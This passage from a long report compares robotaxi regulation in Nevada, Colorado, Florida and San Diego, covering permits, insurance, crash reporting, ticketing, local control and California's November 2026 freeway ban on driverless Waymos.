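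Waymo answers that its software does all of the driving and decides whether to use advice. Waymo has the better case under the engineering definition. A car that gets advice about a blocked lane can still be Level 4, and a Level 4 car is supposed to pull over when the connection fails. The 2-mile-an-hour tool comes close to remote driving, but Waymo had never used it on a real trip when McNamara wrote.

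But the definition covers only the driving, not the whole service. During the power cut, many Waymos could stop without human help but could not get moving again soon enough, and a car stopped in the middle of a street can endanger people around it. Even if each car drives itself, Waymo's service depends on people, which the word "autonomous" tends to obscure.

Waymo could settle much of the argument by publishing how often a worker's answer changes what a car does. The company says that disclosing such figures would help its competitors, which is plausible, but regulators could see them in confidence. The figures would also help regulators judge Waymo's crash record, because its cars built up that record with human help. If each worker covers more cars as the fleet grows, that record may be a poorer guide to how safely the cars and workers will operate together.

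## What Nevada, Colorado and Florida require

The main driverless-car laws in Nevada, Colorado and Florida do not require Waymo to disclose how often its remote workers help the cars. They also let a company put a car on the road with nobody in it before any state official has tested how it drives. San Diego is the exception among the four new cities because California's rules are stricter.

| Question | Nevada | Colorado | Florida |
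|---|---|---|---|
| What must a car do to drive with nobody at the wheel? | Reach a safe state if its driving system fails | Be capable of obeying every law that applies to its driving | Reach a safe state if its driving system fails |
| What does a company need to charge fares? | A permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority | A license from the Public Utilities Commission | Compliance with the state's ride-hailing law |
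| What is the minimum insurance? | $1.5 million per crash | $25,000 per injured person, $50,000 for all injuries in a crash and $15,000 for property | $1 million for death, injury and property damage |
| What crash reports does the state get? | Totals covering the first 6 and 12 months | Each serious crash within 30 days, under a plan from March 2026 | No special reports under the main driverless-car law |
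| Who gets the ticket? | The statute names nobody | The statute names nobody | The driving system is the legal operator, but the main law names nobody to pay |
| What may cities do? | Apply general traffic rules and ordinary business licenses | Apply the same driving standards as for humans | Very little beyond general traffic law |
| Who can halt the service? | The Transportation Authority, on narrow grounds | The State Patrol can impound some cars, and the utilities commission could probably act on a license | The main law gives no agency this power |

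### Nevada's rules for the car

Two Nevada agencies regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) oversees the driving technology under Chapter 482A of the Nevada Revised Statutes, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Nevada Transportation Authority, which also oversees limousines and tow trucks, regulates the business of carrying passengers under Chapter 706B, *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies* (2026).

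Under Nevada's Chapter 482A, a Level 4 or Level 5 car may drive with no human inside if it can reach a "minimal risk condition" when its driving system fails. A minimal risk condition is a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop. Any Level 4 system must already be able to do this, so the requirement is nearly the same as requiring the car to be at least Level 4. It measures little about how well the car drives when everything is working.

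The DMV may require the manufacturer or developer to certify that a car complies with the chapter, or license outside facilities to certify it. But its regulations may not "impose additional requirements upon the operation and testing of autonomous vehicles", which seems to rule out a state driving test. The largest fine it can impose under the chapter is $2,500.

Before testing, a company must also show the DMV proof of $5 million in insurance or put up the same amount as security. It has 10 business days to report any test crash that injures someone or causes more than about $750 in damage.

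Chapter 482A also limits carmakers' liability when another company converts their vehicles. If Waymo's equipment causes a defect in an Ojai, for example, a person injured by it generally cannot recover damages from the van's manufacturer unless the defect existed when the van left the factory.

### Nevada's rules for the business

A company needs a permit from the Transportation Authority to connect passengers to driverless cars "for compensation". Free rides for employees do not appear to count, which would explain how Waymo could plan to remove its specialists in Las Vegas in July when it did not yet have permission to charge the public.

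The Authority must issue the permit within 30 days once it has a complete application and has decided that the company meets the requirements. Most of these concern consumer protection. The company must publish its rates, offer an estimate before the ride, take only electronic payment and inspect each car at least once a year. If it has no wheelchair-accessible car available, it must direct the passenger to a provider that does, where one exists. It may not take a longer route than necessary except to keep the car within its operational design domain, so a Waymo may detour around a road it cannot handle.

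Waymo asked to run up to 1,000 cars in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas and the Strip. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026), dated 16 June, set a 16 July deadline for protests. Local taxi companies filed on the last day and asked to take part in the case.

In their petition, the taxi companies said that Clark County had about 3,530 authorized taxis, while Waymo and Tesla together wanted about 6,000 robotaxis. They argued that approving these fleets under lighter rules would "destroy the taxicab industry". They also cited safety problems elsewhere, including a recall issued after Waymos entered closed highway construction zones, and cars that got stuck in San Francisco traffic on 4 July.

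Vaughn Hartung, chairman of the Nevada Transportation Authority, rejected the petition on 28 July without a hearing. The order appears in the Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) for August. Hartung wrote that state law bars the Authority from applying taxi rules to robotaxi companies. Hartung also found that the past performance of a company's driving system is not a criterion for issuing a permit, so the incidents the taxi companies described would not have been grounds for refusal even if every account were accurate.

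This reading fits the statute well. It also means that Nevada's permit approves the business in advance but not the driving. The law did not require the state to look at Waymo's crash record before licensing it, though a passenger in Las Vegas might reasonably assume that the state had.

### The approvals of 20 August 2026

The Nevada Transportation Authority's commissioners unanimously approved three companies' applications to run autonomous vehicle networks on 20 August, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Waymo may run up to 1,000 cars in the first 12 months after its permit is issued. Tesla may run up to 5,000, and Aviari Services, a subsidiary of Uber, up to 1,000.

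Each of the three companies received the limit it had requested. Together, the limits allow 7,000 cars, about twice the number of authorized taxis reported by the taxi companies. None of the three is likely to reach its limit soon. Waymo started with a few dozen cars in Las Vegas, and EVWire reported that a Tesla engineer told the commissioners the company would be "extremely happy" with about 2,500 in Nevada over the next year. Tesla's previous interim order had allowed it only 10 cars, in a corridor along the Strip.

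Before the Authority issues a permit, the company has to submit its fares, inspection documents and proof of insurance, and let officials review its app. The commissioners also required each company to give first responders a 24-hour emergency contact.

The approved territory includes Harry Reid International Airport, but a company needs separate consent from the Clark County Department of Aviation to serve the airport. Waymo presumably had that consent by 21 October, when it began airport trips.

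Waymo also needs the Authority's approval before it changes its operational design domain, its operating parameters or its geofence, the boundary within which the cars may drive. How often it will need approval depends on its application, parts of which Hartung allowed it to keep confidential. The approval requirement may be open to challenge, because Nevada reserves requirements on driving technology for the DMV, and "operational design domain" is a term from the DMV's chapter. If a company objected, a court might have to decide the limits of the Authority's power.

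Under the state's announcement, companies have 120 days from the issue of their permits to start operating. The draft order for Aviari instead gives the company 120 days from the order to meet the conditions for a permit. If Waymo's order had the same wording, its deadline would have been 18 December. The difference hardly matters for Waymo, which took its first public riders in Las Vegas 25 days after the approval.

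### What Nevada learns after the launch, and what it can do

The $1.5 million insurance requirement applies from when the company accepts a ride request until the last passenger gets out. The main crash reports to the Authority cover the same period, so they leave out crashes involving an empty Waymo waiting for a ride request.

The reports also come late and contain little detail. A company must report the crashes from its first 6 months of operation within 7 months of receiving its permit, and those from its first 12 months within 13 months. Each report gives the number of crashes and the highest, lowest and average amounts paid for injuries and property damage. If Waymo received its permit between 20 August and 14 September, its first report is due between late March and mid-April 2027.

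These figures are mainly meant to help the Authority judge whether $1.5 million of insurance is enough. They would be of little use for judging how safely the cars drive, because they omit mileage and the cause of each crash. The Authority must keep the companies' reports confidential, though it sends combined figures to the legislature. Nevada officials can learn more from the crash reports that Waymo files with the federal government.

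The Authority can inspect a company's trip, complaint and crash records, but only as far as needed to investigate complaints. The company may withhold proprietary information, which might well include its remote assistance figures.

The Authority's power to stop the service is also narrow. It may suspend or revoke a permit, or impose a fine of up to $100,000 per violation, if a violation is willful and endangers the public "in a manner unrelated to the provisions of chapter 482A". Knowingly sending out vans with worn tires might meet both conditions. A software fault that sends vans through red lights probably would not, because it would be unintentional and would concern the driving technology.

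That leaves the DMV, but Chapter 482A does not expressly give it the power to suspend a service. It might be able to act indirectly, because a company may not send a passenger a car that fails to comply with the chapter. A finding that Waymo's cars could not meet the chapter's requirements should therefore stop the rides. No such case had come to light in Nevada by early December, and it is unclear how many mistakes the DMV would need to see before making that finding.

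Local governments have even less authority. Las Vegas and Clark County may require an ordinary business license, but may not require a robotaxi permit, charge a special tax or make rules that do not apply to other motorists. Airports are the main exception, since they can require permits and charge fees.

### Colorado's 2017 law

Colorado's rules come mostly from *Senate Bill 17-213* (2017), which runs to about four pages; the state has no equivalent of Nevada's two chapters. A person may use an automated driving system if it "is capable of complying with every state and federal law" that applies to what the system is doing. The company does not have to prove this before using the system.

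Colorado requires a company to get approval from the State Patrol and the Department of Transportation before it tests a driving system that cannot yet obey the law. A slow shuttle that cannot handle an ordinary intersection might fall under this rule. Waymo says its cars can obey traffic law, so it does not need the approval.

The word "capable" leaves much room for argument. A Waymo that makes one illegal turn may still be capable of making a legal one, as a careless human driver is. The state would have a better case that the system does not meet the requirement if the whole fleet kept making the same mistake after Waymo knew about it.

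The law removes requirements that make sense only for humans, such as holding a driver's license, but keeps the rules on physical driving. It also stops state agencies and local governments from setting standards for driving systems that differ from those for human drivers. Denver, for example, cannot ban Waymos from turning left at an intersection unless it bans human drivers from doing so too.

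Ordinary insurance rules also apply. *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026), a survey for Connecticut's legislature, lists Colorado's minimum coverage as $25,000 for one injured person, $50,000 for everyone injured in a crash and $15,000 for property damage. Companies testing systems that cannot yet obey the law generally need far more, including $5 million of umbrella insurance. Waymo may well carry much more than the state requires.

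### Colorado's missing regulator

When Waymo began testing in Denver, local officials struggled to work out who was in charge. *As Waymo Rolls in Denver, Colorado Lacks Oversight Agency*, a 2025 Denver Post report carried by Government Technology, found that no state agency provided independent oversight. The city's transportation officials did not know where Waymo charged and stored its cars. City and state authorities could not say whether Waymo would share rider data or whether police would use recordings from the cars.

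Kevin Bommer, who heads the Colorado Municipal League, an association of cities and towns, said he would not know who at the state a worried member should contact. Shoshana Lew, the director of the Department of Transportation, defended the arrangement as appropriate while the vehicles were still becoming established. Lew acknowledged that the state's autonomous vehicle task force was only advisory, but expected the Public Utilities Commission and other agencies to provide oversight eventually.

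The commission licenses companies that carry passengers for money. In March 2026 it planned to license Waymo, require insurance and set other safety conditions once paid service began, according to Hoodline's *Snow Or No, Waymo Robotaxis Set To Invade Denver Streets* (2026). Waymo would have 30 days to report any crash that injured someone or caused more than $5,000 in property damage. These reports would be much more useful than Nevada's totals because officials could look at each crash while the evidence was fairly fresh.

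Hoodline's article is an AI-assisted summary of Denver Post reporting, so it is weaker evidence than a commission order. It also reports that officials would not approve full commercial service until they had seen how the cars handled ice and snow. This seems doubtful, because Denver had hardly any snow that winter and Waymo opened to the public on 1 September. A special snow test for robotaxis would also be hard to reconcile with the 2017 law, which bars state agencies from holding driving systems to different standards.

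The status of Waymo's license is unclear. Neither a copy nor a list of its conditions had become public by early December. Waymo presumably needed the license before it could charge passengers, but the commission's spokesperson had told The Denver Post that the commission would formally step in after Waymo started carrying them. The planned crash-reporting requirement may therefore be in force, but there is no firm evidence that it is.

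Colorado's legislature has shown some interest in tighter rules. In 2025 it passed a bill to ban driverless trucks, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it. The bill would probably not have stopped Waymo's vans, though the veto suggested that Polis, who had publicly welcomed Waymo to the state, would resist similar limits on robotaxis. No 2026 state law changing the rules for robotaxis had been found by early December, and Smith's July survey still lists the 2017 provision as current.

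### Tickets and impounded cars in Colorado

In most collisions, police can deal with the human driver as usual. In Denver's first reported collision involving a Waymo, the Waymo had stopped at an unmarked crosswalk on West 8th Avenue when a driver who was following too closely hit another car, which then hit the Waymo. Westword reported that police cited that driver and found no sign that the Waymo had caused the crash.

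Police have less guidance for cases where the Waymo is at fault. The Colorado State Patrol's notice to motorists, *Colorado requires drivers to be responsible*, warns that officers will still cite drivers who are using automated features. That makes sense for someone at the wheel of a partly automated car and would probably apply to a Waymo specialist during testing. The notice does not explain what an officer should do when the driver's seat is empty.

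The 2017 law does not settle who should be ticketed either. It lets "a person" use a driving system, and in ordinary legal usage "a person" can include a company. Waymo is therefore the most natural recipient of a ticket, rather than a passenger who only chose the destination. But this is an inference from the wording, and Denver police had not publicly explained their approach when Waymo was testing there in 2025.

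A State Patrol officer who has probable cause to believe that someone has tested a noncompliant system without approval may impound or immobilize the vehicle. To get it back, the person responsible must obtain approval or sign an affidavit promising to stop using the system in Colorado without approval. The law refers to testing, so Waymo could argue that this power does not extend to a commercial service. The utilities commission could probably suspend a license, depending on its rules and the conditions it set.

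### Florida treats the system as the operator

Of the three states, Florida has the clearest law on driving without a human in the car. Section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes, *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), allows a fully autonomous car to drive whether or not a human operator is inside. While the driving system is on, it counts as the car's operator under Florida traffic law. Another Florida statute, *Exemption* (2023), exempts such a car from the chapter on driver's licenses.

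Florida, like Nevada, requires an autonomous car to be able to reach a safe state if its driving system fails. The Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles* (2025) gives the example of stopping completely and turning on the hazard lights. If this section of the statutes conflicts with an NHTSA rule, the federal rule prevails.

Section 316.85 does not require a company to apply for approval before it drives in Tampa. To run a robotaxi service, a company must follow the state's law for ride-hailing companies like Uber and Lyft, except for the parts that can apply only to human drivers, such as background checks.

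According to Smith, Florida requires at least $1 million of liability coverage for cars on an on-demand network, along with smaller amounts of other coverage. The car's owner, the network or both may provide this insurance under the Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements*. This choice would matter if Waymo worked with a partner that owned the cars or ran the app.

Local governments in Florida may not tax robotaxis, charge them fees or impose any other requirement on them. Tampa therefore cannot cap Waymo's fleet or require it to share data as a condition of operating. The city can still ask Waymo to cooperate, and Waymo has reasons to agree, but the city has little leverage. Airports and seaports, however, may designate pickup areas and charge reasonable fees in line with what similar services pay.

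Florida's Section 316.85 requires no special crash reports for robotaxis and gives no state agency express power to suspend a service for bad driving. Officials could use general laws or take a company to court, and federal regulators can act on a safety defect, but these options are all less direct than withdrawing a permit.

A law firm's note from June, *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida* (Smatko, 2026), found no reported Florida decision on injuries caused by a fully autonomous car. If a Waymo hits someone in Tampa, the lawyers may therefore have to argue from older cases about defective products and careless drivers.

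Florida last amended section 316.85 in 2019, according to the state senate's 2024 version. Smith's survey still listed the $1 million insurance rule in July 2026. As of early December, no 2026 change to either was known.

### The same illegal turn in three cities

Suppose an empty Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger turns left despite a "no left turn" sign. Nobody is hurt, but a police officer sees the turn and switches on the siren. The car pulls over, and the officer speaks to one of Waymo's remote workers.

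The turn is illegal in Las Vegas because Nevada's traffic laws still apply to the car. Chapter 482A treats the driving system as performing the physical acts that the law would require of a human driver, but it does not specify who should receive a ticket. The officer might try to cite Waymo as the car's owner, and DMV regulations or local police policy may cover this in more detail. The DMV could impose its own fine of up to $2,500 only if the turn also broke Chapter 482A, and one mistake would hardly show that the car was incapable of obeying traffic law. The Transportation Authority could not suspend the permit, since nothing suggests that Waymo broke the law on purpose. Without a crash, the turn would not appear in Waymo's crash reports to the Authority.

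The turn is also illegal in Denver, and Waymo would most likely get the ticket. The State Patrol would have little reason to impound the car over one turn. Under the utilities commission's plan, Waymo would not have to report the turn, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged.

In Tampa, the driving system was clearly the operator under Florida law, which would have protected a passenger from blame if one had been inside. But software cannot pay a fine or appear in court, so a person or company still has to answer for it. The officer would presumably write the ticket to Waymo, although section 316.85 does not provide for this.

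Texas has a clearer procedure, but it takes more work. The police submit a sworn affidavit to the municipal court, and the citation goes to the car's registered owner. Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026) reported in June that Austin police had issued only six such citations for moving violations. An officer there complained that ticketing a human driver takes only a few minutes, so the small number may reflect the paperwork as much as the cars' behavior. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* reported that police in San Bruno, California, could not ticket a Waymo they saw make an apparently illegal U-turn, because state law at the time allowed such citations only for human drivers.

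A traffic ticket deters a company less than it deters a person. A person who keeps making illegal turns may pay higher insurance premiums and eventually lose their license, but a fine of a few hundred dollars means almost nothing to Alphabet, and the car has no driver's license to lose. The ticket is more useful as a way to alert Waymo to a mistake. If Waymo's map is missing a no-turn sign, every Waymo in the city may make the same illegal turn, and one software or map update can correct them all. It would help if the police had to report such mistakes to Waymo and to a state agency that could check the fix, but none of the three states' main driverless-car laws requires this.

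The differences grow if the car hits a cyclist and causes $400,000 of injuries. The minimum insurance in Nevada or Florida would cover all of it. In Colorado it would cover $25,000, and the cyclist would have to recover the other $375,000 from Waymo or any additional insurance. Waymo can afford this, but a small robotaxi company might not.

Colorado would probably learn about that crash first, since the commission's plan would give Waymo 30 days to report it. Nevada's Transportation Authority might learn of it months later, and only as part of a crash total. In Florida, Waymo would have to follow the ordinary crash-reporting rules. It would also have to report to NHTSA in all three states.

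### Light rules or prior approval

Colorado's legislators justified the 2017 law in its text, writing that human error contributes to most crashes and that driving systems could therefore reduce deaths by up to 90%. The 90% figure does not follow, because software can make mistakes that a human would not. But the underlying argument is sound, because if robotaxis are safer than human drivers, every month that a state spends on approvals leaves more people exposed to the greater risk of human driving.

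Statewide rules also suit cars that cross city limits. A Waymo in Denver can drive into Glendale and back within minutes, so requiring a separate permit in each city would make little sense. This is a good argument against local permits, but not against a single state permit.

David Hildebrand, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Denver, warned in a Government Technology report that officials may lack the expertise to oversee driverless systems. Approval from officials without that expertise could give the public false confidence. In 2021 members of Colorado's task force supported a driverless shuttle service in Golden, near Denver. The shuttles rarely went faster than 10 miles an hour, stalled at roundabouts and had several collisions, and the city ended the service within a year, according to the same report.

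Existing businesses can also use approval hearings to keep out competitors. The Las Vegas taxi companies raised real safety incidents, but they also had thousands of jobs and a lot of money at stake. If Nevada had let them argue about both at a hearing, they could have delayed Waymo for reasons unrelated to safety.

The best argument for prior approval is that a state has the most leverage before a service opens. Waymo wants to launch, so it has a strong reason to answer questions about its crash record, remote staff and emergency plans. Once thousands of people rely on the service, shutting it down becomes harder both politically and legally. Prior approval would also allow someone outside Waymo to question its decision to remove the specialists. Bommer argued that somebody at the state should know what will happen before the cars are driving around.

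The weakness of these laws is most obvious after a service launches. A state can reasonably let Waymo start with a few dozen cars if the state learns quickly about serious failures and can stop the service when they continue. Nevada gets its crash totals too late for this and can suspend a permit only on narrow grounds. Florida's main driverless-car law doesn't require special reports or give the state power to suspend a service. Colorado's planned 30-day reports would be a clear improvement if the commission has put them into effect and has staff who can interpret them.

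Nevada may revise its rules. When the approvals were announced, Kristopher Sanchez, who directs the department that includes the Transportation Authority, said he supported the Authority's commitment to reviewing the rules as the companies grow. The Authority can change some of its own regulations. However, a violation must be willful and unrelated to the driving technology before the Authority can suspend a permit, and only the legislature can remove that requirement.

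## San Diego and California's permits

Waymo needed approval from two California agencies before it could drive without a specialist and charge the public for rides in San Diego. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) controls where and how driverless cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission controls whether a company may carry passengers in them.

### The two permissions

The California DMV issues separate permits for testing with a specialist in the car, testing with nobody at the wheel, and deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. To get a deployment permit, a company has to describe its operational design domain (the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive) and submit evidence that they are safe within it. The DMV reviews the evidence but does not give the cars a driving test, so California also relies heavily on Waymo's judgment. But the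 DMV sees the evidence before deployment and can refuse the permit or restrict it later.

The commission regulates Waymo as a charter-party carrier, the legal category for limousines. The commission runs pilot and deployment programs for autonomous cars with and without a driver. Companies may charge fares only in the deployment programs. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), the company joined these programs one at a time between July 2019 and August 2023. Its DMV deployment permit dates from September 2021.

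Waymo therefore had both permissions when it chose San Diego, and only had to extend them to a new area and a new vehicle. The employee rides that summer probably needed only the DMV's approval, because Waymo's staff were not paying customers.

### How Waymo extended its permits to San Diego

Waymo (2025) announced its San Diego launch on 3 November 2025, while it was still working to expand its deployment permits. The DMV approved the expansion on 21 November. The amended permit added large parts of northern and southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and covered both the Ojai and the Jaguar.

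The DMV did not change the other limits, which were already broad. Waymo could drive on any type of road, including freeways, at any speed limit and any hour, and in all rain and fog. The main exclusion was driverless operation on roads with widespread snow or ice buildup.

The snow limit matters little in San Diego, but it is informative about Denver. It comes from Waymo's description of its system, and the company repeated it in January 2026, writing that it would not allow such driving "at this time". The limit has no legal force in Colorado, and Waymo may have changed its approach since. It is still the clearest public statement of what the company thought its driverless cars could handle a few months before it removed the specialists in Denver.

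On 28 January, Waymo filed its advice letter, a formal request that the commission's staff can usually approve without a hearing. Waymo had to file one because it was changing its service in ways that affected its passenger safety plan, which explains how it protects riders.

About five weeks after the San Francisco power cut, Waymo revised the plan to cover the Ojai and the larger territory. The revised plan described new features that let riders change the pickup or drop-off point in real time, honk the horn, and report urgent problems through an on-screen prompt. Support staff could also arrange a replacement car if a trip broke down. A new team would run emergency exercises, and Waymo was exploring closer coordination with local emergency managers.

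Anyone had until 17 February, a period of 20 days, to protest. As of early December, no protest or record of the commission's decision had been found. The letter would take effect only when the staff approved it in writing, so Waymo presumably had approval before it charged its first passengers in San Diego.

The commission was probably not the reason San Diego had to wait until September. It approved Waymo's previous plan, dated March 2025, on 1 May 2025, so the review took two months at most. At the same pace, Waymo would have had its answer by the end of March 2026, five months before the launch.

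The local testing may have taken longer. Muller (2026) reported in *Waymo speeds across America* that Waymo began testing in San Diego with people in the driver's seat in January 2026. Measured from then rather than from Waymo's 2025 visit, San Diego took between five and eight months to reach driverless operation, compared with about ten in Denver. That gives slightly more support to Waymo's claim that new launches are getting faster.

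### The campaign for local control

The DMV and the commission share authority over driverless cars, according to a report to the Los Angeles City Council (2025). Neither permission comes from a city. San Diego's taxis need permits from the Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), the public agency that also runs the city's buses and trolleys, but Waymo can compete for the same passengers without MTS approval.

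Soon after Waymo's announcement, MTS's taxi committee voted on 19 November 2025 to recommend that the full board challenge Waymo before both state agencies, according to Times of San Diego (2025). The DMV approved the expansion two days later.

The full board voted 12 to 1 on 15 January to oppose further expansion without local regulation or oversight. Times of San Diego (2026) reported that the board planned formal protests to the DMV and the commission, and would try to keep driverless cars from serving San Diego International Airport. The board also wanted communities to have a vote on whether the cars could operate there.

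The commission would probably have rejected a protest about taxi jobs, because its rules for advice letters generally do not let protesters reopen settled policies, and it had decided years earlier to allow driverless passenger service. A protest about a gap in the passenger safety plan would have had a better chance.

Accessibility could have been one such gap. In March the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board (2026) warned the City Council that older people who struggle with smartphones could be stranded with no human present to help. It asked the council to make accessibility a condition of any deployment. The council had no power to impose that condition, so the board would have done better to send its request to the commission.

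### What the council did in September

On 14 September, when Waymo had been carrying members of the public in San Diego for 13 days, the City Council passed a resolution asking the state for more power. Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reported that the vote was unanimous. A Newsweek headline that month, "San Diego Cracks Down on Waymo", overstated what the council had done.

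The resolution called on the Legislature and Governor Gavin Newsom to "restore local control over autonomous vehicle passenger service", according to KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026). It also supported protections for workers who could lose income to AI and driverless cars, and it backed H.R. 10033, a bill in Congress that would require robotaxi companies to coordinate with emergency services.

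The San Diego City Council's resolution does not bind Waymo, though a council needs no special legal authority to lobby the state. Giraudet (2026), in *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*, more accurately called it a first step in trying to regulate autonomous vehicle companies. Waymo kept operating after the resolution passed, opened the service to everyone a month later and then extended it to La Jolla.

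Jobs were central to the sponsors' case. Councilmembers Sean Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert said thousands of San Diegans drive taxis, ride-hailing cars and delivery vehicles for a living. Elo-Rivera, who chairs the MTS taxi committee, had told KGTV that the city should take time to work out how a new technology would affect people's livelihoods and how to soften the effects. Neither state permit is designed to address those effects. But a local veto would be a blunt way to help drivers and would deprive residents of any safety benefit.

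The argument based on emergencies is stronger. Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, gave recent reports of driverless taxis obstructing first responders as background to the vote. San Diego runs its own police and fire departments, so a Waymo that blocks a fire engine disrupts a city service, and city staff know which streets the engines use.

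The main argument against local control is again that robotaxis cross city limits, and San Diego County has 18 cities. Even without a veto, cities could set pickup zones, get data on blocked streets, or collect a penalty when a robotaxi obstructs an emergency crew.

California legislators have tried both approaches. Senate Bill 915 would have let cities issue their own permits to self-driving car companies, according to KTVU's *California 'Waymo' bill aims to give cities more authority*, but it did not become law. Senate Bill 1246, introduced by Senator Dave Cortese, was narrower. A resolution before the Los Angeles City Council (2026) in April listed its main terms:

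- A penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle for obstructing an emergency operation, payable to the local government.
- A penalty of $5,000 for each violation of the bill's rules on staffing and response, with three or more violations being grounds for suspending or revoking a permit.
- Monthly public reports on stoppages, obstructions, response times and incidents in which someone had to take manual control.

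The monthly reports would have included some of the figures on human help that Waymo treats as trade secrets. There was no sign by early December that the bill had become law.

### Notices of noncompliance

Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The state authorized these notices in 2024 through Assembly Bill 1777. California counts the company that installs the driving system as a manufacturer, so the notice goes to Waymo rather than to Jaguar or Zeekr. Waymo must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours.

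The notice is meant to give the DMV a record it can use when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a permit. Unlike an ordinary traffic ticket, it has no set fine. If an empty Waymo ignored a "no left turn" sign in San Diego, the DMV would learn about it within days.

The law that requires an emergency phone line also lets emergency officials mark off an area by electronic message. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. This could help at a fire if the cars can find a way out.

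The system still depends on an officer seeing the violation and writing it up. No count of the notices was public by early December, so it is unclear how often police use them or whether any contributed to the DMV's decision to take Waymo off the freeways.

### The freeway restriction of 11 November

Waymo had offered public rides on California freeways for about a year when the DMV stopped them. On 18 May 2026, Waymo vehicles drove into active freeway work zones, and the DMV imposed restrictions and required corrective action. Waymo paused its freeway rides that month, filed a federal recall over the problem in June, and resumed the rides later in the year.

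Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three more Waymos entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. During a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it, usually so a crew can clear the road ahead. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

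On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on all state freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. The restriction covered both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo could not send empty cars onto the freeways either. It could still test there with a specialist at the wheel.

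The order became public on 17 November, six days after it took effect. Waymo described the Route 101 incidents as "recent freeway construction zone encounters" in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company told reporters that the incidents involved no injuries or collisions, called them "largely isolated incidents", and said it was working with state officials to resume freeway driving.

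Three cars entered the same closure, so Waymo's description of the incident as "isolated" is hard to accept. Waymo's cars share their software, so one gap in it can cause many cars to make the same mistake. The cars had also made this type of mistake in May, and the corrective steps since then had evidently not fixed it. Waymo could support its description by publishing how many freeway closures its cars handle correctly for each one they wrongly enter, but it has not done so.

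The absence of injuries is only mildly reassuring, because the cars had entered places where people work on foot. With the dry-road friction value used earlier, a car needs about 61 meters to brake to a stop from 65 miles an hour, compared with 13 meters from 30. A car that recognizes a work zone late is therefore much less likely to stop in time on a freeway than on a city street.

Waymo has answered earlier criticism by citing its low crash rates. But in its January letter, the company said the human benchmarks on its public safety site were for surface streets, which don't include freeways. Even a very good record on surface streets would not resolve the DMV's complaint.

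The DMV acted within six days of the Burlingame incident and restricted only the type of road where the problem had occurred. Nevada's Transportation Authority probably could not have done the same, because its powers are narrower. This is good evidence for California's system, although the state had let Waymo return to the freeways after May with a fix that later failed.

On 18 November, Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that San Diego transportation officials had renewed their call for local powers, citing the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station in the city. The ban weakens their case on freeways, because the state had just shown it could act there. The trolley incident supports their case better, because the local transit agency knows its stations far better than the DMV does.

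### The national pause and the four new cities

Waymo also took its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets, where the California DMV has no authority. The company told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that it had done so temporarily to "evaluate our performance". This was consistent, since Waymo used the same driving system in every city and could not easily argue that a work zone in Phoenix was safer than one in Burlingame.

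The pause stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). None of the four new cities had freeway rides, so riders there did not lose any existing service.

| Place | Public freeway rides before November | What keeps driverless Waymos off freeways | Who decides when they return |
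|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area and Los Angeles County | Yes | The DMV's restriction | The DMV |
| San Diego | No | The DMV's restriction | The DMV |
| Phoenix, Miami and Austin | Yes | Waymo's own pause | Waymo |
| Denver, Las Vegas and Tampa | No | Waymo's own pause | Waymo |

Riders in the new cities can no longer expect freeway rides soon, which matters most for longer trips. La Jolla is about 12 miles from downtown San Diego. A car averaging 60 miles an hour on Interstate 5 would cover that in 12 minutes, while one averaging 25 on ordinary streets would take about 29. Extending the service area to La Jolla is less useful if many riders can get there much faster in an Uber. Denver has a similar problem with its airport, which is more than 20 miles from downtown.

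Waymo is in a weaker position in San Diego than in the other three cities because it cannot decide when to begin driverless freeway tests there. The November 2025 permit had included San Diego's freeways, so Waymo lost a permission it had not yet used for public rides. In Denver, Las Vegas and Tampa, Waymo could in principle resume once it was satisfied with its own review, though doing so would be awkward while California still considered the cars an imminent hazard.

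Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants Waymo to show that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. Potter reported that the agency had given no timeline. It also has not published a pass mark, such as a number of closures the cars must handle without a mistake. As of 5 December, there were no reports that the DMV had lifted the restriction or that Waymo had resumed driverless freeway rides in any other state.

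## Federal recalls and investigations

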